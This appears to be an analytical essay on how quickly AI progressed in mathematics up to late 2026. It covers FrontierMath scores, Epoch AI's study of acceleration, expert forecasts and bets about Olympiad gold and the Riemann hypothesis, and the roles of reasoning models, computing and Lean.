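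Odds make the steps easier to compare, because a percentage cannot rise much once it is near 100. The odds of a right answer rose more than 11-fold between July and November 2025 and 2.6-fold between November and March. Between March and June they rose 12-fold, or 4.5-fold if the faulty problems had the largest possible effect. The early steps are also uncertain, because Grok 4's 2% was a single right answer in a run with many network errors, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the testers let models use ten times as much text per problem. Given these uncertainties, Tier 4 cannot show whether progress sped up in the spring of 2026.

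By September, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, according to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI had by then launched a replacement, a set of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August (Burnham, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, the April 2026 study that found acceleration on three of four metrics, was a more careful attempt to distinguish a jump from a change of slope. The metrics were Epoch AI's general capabilities index, METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined index of several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

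For each metric, Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It judged them by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done for cost laws. It fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the test.

On the three metrics that had accelerated, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual metrics, so the study could not determine the exact rate or prove that the change came in a single break.

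WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. In that test, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Companies had not trained their models for such conditions. But the WeirdML data covered only about a year before the reasoning models, so a break in the trend might have been hard to see.

On the general index, the one-off jump was about 6 points, or one year of progress at the old rate, which is too small for AI Impacts to have counted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Steady progress, at 6 points a year until September 2024 and 14 a year afterwards, accounts for about 14 of the 20 points between them, and the jump accounts for the rest.

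Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 on the index by September 2026. That is 16 points above GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 15 points a year, which is close to the rate since late 2024. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone, only a few months' progress above its general score. The index therefore kept to its trend between a model that could win Olympiad gold and one that could solve ten major open problems.

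### Forecasts and outcomes

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI built before the Olympiad could win gold under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025, a question set out in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano put the probability at less than 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

They also agreed in advance how much the result should change people's trust in each of them. Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so if it happened, someone who had trusted both men equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If it did not, Christiano would gain only a factor of about 1.1 (his 92% probability of no gold divided by Yudkowsky's 84%). Christiano later thought people should perhaps adjust their trust by less than this, because neither man had studied the question carefully.

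An AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, the last of the four years. Readers disagreed about whether OpenAI's model met every condition, but AI could clearly perform at that level that year. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving a contest's hardest problem at less than 4%, and the 2025 model did not solve that problem. He had said that gold without the hardest problem would change his mind in the same direction, but by less.

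Larger groups did no better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 people, some experts in the subjects and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on other questions. On average, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students, superforecasters gave models a 9% chance of scoring as high as they did, and experts gave them 21%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. But both were too cautious about AI, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

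The median forecast in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* was almost exactly right about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. It helped that the respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead and that o3 had just raised the score from 2% to 24%. People can extrapolate a metric once it is moving and somewhere in the middle of its range.

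Forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis had no such metric behind them:

| When | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Buzzard | No proof at the press of a button within ten years |
| July 2025 | Litt | "Obviously not" clearly on the horizon |
| September 2025 | Buzzard | "Currently science fiction" |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, a forecasting site | 2040s |
| October 2026 | Terence Tao, a Fields medallist | Perhaps 2050 |
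| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | 2035 |

Buzzard made the 2023 guess in the abstract for his talk to undergraduates, also called *Will computers prove theorems?* He imagined entering the hypothesis into a machine and getting a correct proof back at the press of a button. Taken literally, the guess may still be right about this problem, because Alpöge did more than press a button. He says he guided Claude to the right setting before it overtook him. But most of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October came from one prompt to one model, so a machine like the one Buzzard imagined already exists for many other problems.

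The Metaculus and Tao forecasts come from Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Metaculus forecast is probably a little unfair to the site's users, since many do not keep their numbers up to date. Tao made his forecast about ten days after the quasi-Riemann result. In the same period, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. Claude's own forecast was a 0.05% chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days.

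These forecasters probably did not expect the existing trend to reach the Riemann hypothesis at all. If they had simply misread the trend, an error of nine years, at 14 or 15 points a year, would mean they had misjudged the required level of AI by about 130 points on Epoch AI's index. The entire gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra was only 36 points. Tao said that the problem needed "something beyond current AI", and in March he had said that mathematicians were fairly sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The forecasters thought a component was missing, but AI systems of the existing kind turned out to be able to supply whatever was missing.

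In March 2025 Litt bet on the broader question, wagering at three to one that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. At those odds he would break even if AI had a 25% chance of succeeding. Besiroglu took the other side of the bet. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (Besiroglu, 2025) specifies number theory and a limit of $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge. In February 2026, three months before the first famous problem was resolved, he wrote that he now expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

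### A faster trend meets a threshold

The best-supported explanation is that progress sped up in late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that this faster progress brought models to the level needed to finish a research proof in 2026. At the earlier rate, the general index would have taken about six years to gain the 36 points it gained in a little over two.

The threshold explains why the results came in 2026, although the slope had changed more than a year earlier. As with any task of many steps, the share of attempts that produce a complete proof can stay near zero while each step becomes more reliable. Companies can also make many attempts and keep only a successful one. Suppose a model makes 300 independent attempts at a problem. If each has a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 3%. That rises to 26% if each has a 0.1% chance, and to 95% at 1%. In all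 three cases, a single attempt would almost certainly fail.

There is direct evidence that models could prove more than they had been used to prove. One of Astra's ten solutions in August was a proof that a certain unusual kind of group exists. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, then proved the same thing in their ordinary chat windows. People could have had at least this result earlier if they had asked. Knowing that the problem was solvable may have helped people choose what to ask the older models, but it did not give the models a proof.

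Success also depended on the problem, so there was no single threshold. OpenAI's October release came from attempts at about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. It contained 372 groups of results, so the success rate was very roughly 9%. The model could not solve some of the other problems, and perhaps would have solved others with more time.

Working mathematicians seem to have crossed thresholds of their own that summer. The share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, an eightfold increase in the odds. Some of the rise may be due to authors becoming more willing to admit using AI, and only 6% of the August preprints credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

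The weak point of this explanation is that Epoch AI's index covers only public models. In September and October, OpenAI used an unreleased model that may have been well above the trend, and METR found that Anthropic's internal progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. The index could therefore miss a further change of slope in 2026 if it occurred in models that outsiders cannot test.

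### Was a missing component supplied?

Reasoning models were a new method, and mathematics suited it unusually well because developers trained the models partly by rewarding right answers, and computers can check many mathematical answers. In the same months, companies also gave models more computing power to work through each problem. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes, so it is unclear which mattered most.

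In 2023, Buzzard thought the missing component was the link between a language model and a proof assistant. The record supports him only in part. That link brought the silver medal in 2024, but the gold-medal model of 2025 worked without Lean, and Astra translated its ten solutions into Lean only after finding them. Szegedy's plan was also only partly right. Machines did learn to translate mathematics, as he predicted, but they did not have to translate the literature before they could solve hard problems.

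Proof assistants mattered more for trust. In First Proof, the public models had presented their eight wrong proofs as confidently as their two right ones, and experts had to read all ten. Nobody could have read 17 million lines about the Riemann hypothesis in a day. With Lean, mathematicians could accept the result before they started trying to understand it.

Many of the results did not need a new mathematical idea either. Keating says the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. Gowers made a similar remark about the clever arguments that models produced earlier in the year, and added that much good human mathematics also combines existing techniques. This fits Weitzman's picture of inventors who try pairs of existing ideas. A model that can draw on nearly the whole literature can try combinations that no single person would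 think of. The Riemann proof seems to go further. Alpöge says Claude left him in awe tens of times, once with a suggestion that he says would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

### Money, computing and people

Companies worked harder on mathematics, and by 2026 several had made it a top priority, partly to persuade investors that they were on the way to superintelligence, as Howlett explains. But more computing explains only some of the results. The text that Astra generated to solve its ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's list prices for an existing model. The average solution in the October release took about three hours of the ChatGPT Pro service that ordinary subscribers get, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

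In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost millions of dollars, which is thousands of times as much as each of Astra's ten solutions. So spending probably determined when the hardest problems were solved, while most of the results depended on a better model. These figures exclude the cost of training that model, and OpenAI did not publish the computing time for individual problems in October.

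More people joined in, as Buzzard had hoped, and the Lean library they built gave companies material to train their systems on. By September 2025 several firms had systems that could solve Olympiad problems in Lean without help. The additional volunteers may therefore have hastened the change, but mostly by supplying training material, and no number of volunteers could have matched the pace of the final stage.

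New results also began to lead to others. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis starts with a theorem that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. This resembles the growing stock of ideas in Weitzman's model, and AI's help with AI research may have added a second feedback loop. Neither feedback loop makes the events of 2026 a phase transition in the strict sense, because nobody has identified a control parameter or measured its critical value.

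### Signs in 2024 and 2025

Most of the signs people look for in a slow field were visible by the end of 2025. AlphaProof was a crude prototype in July 2024, and within a year a better system had won gold. FrontierMath scores had risen from 2% to about 40%. In September 2025 the start-up Math Inc. announced that its system had formalized a proof of the prime number theorem that people had first broken into small pieces. That autumn Tao and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson each reported results in which GPT-5 had helped with important steps.

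The share of problems that any model had ever solved was also available as a finer metric. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that this share was 57% for FrontierMath, while no single model scored 50% on the main set until March 2026. The finer metric was thus about five months ahead of the best single score, but this is only one case and the lead may not hold in others.

Similar signs had misled people about AI in 1965. In 2025, by contrast, the metrics were rising fast enough to bring research problems within reach in a few years, and computers could check the answers. Even so, sensible people who knew about the signs drew other conclusions. After the Olympiad gold, Litt listed obstacles that still kept AI from doing good research, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that some of these problems might be solved soon, or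 might have been already.

A few people read the signs well. Besiroglu took the other side of Litt's bet in March 2025. Before any of these signs existed, Szegedy had predicted that machines would find proofs better than people do by about 2029, which was much closer than most predictions. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, suggested in March 2023 that AI might be able to write a passable PhD dissertation within a couple of years. A professor in the audience found this preposterous. No such dissertation had appeared by March 2025, but Gowers's experiment came 14 months later. Haggstrom's judgement carries extra weight because in 2004 he had also rightly rejected a claim that a method of numerical computing was about to transform mathematics.

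Other successful predictions may have been luck. On 21 December 2024, the day after OpenAI announced o3's score, Matt Schwartz bet that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026, and he won $200. In July 2026 an X user called Myk predicted that it would be proved on 21 November, which turned out to be one day after Alpöge's announcement. But Myk also predicted that the proof would fit in a tweet and that Gödel's theorems would be refuted in February.
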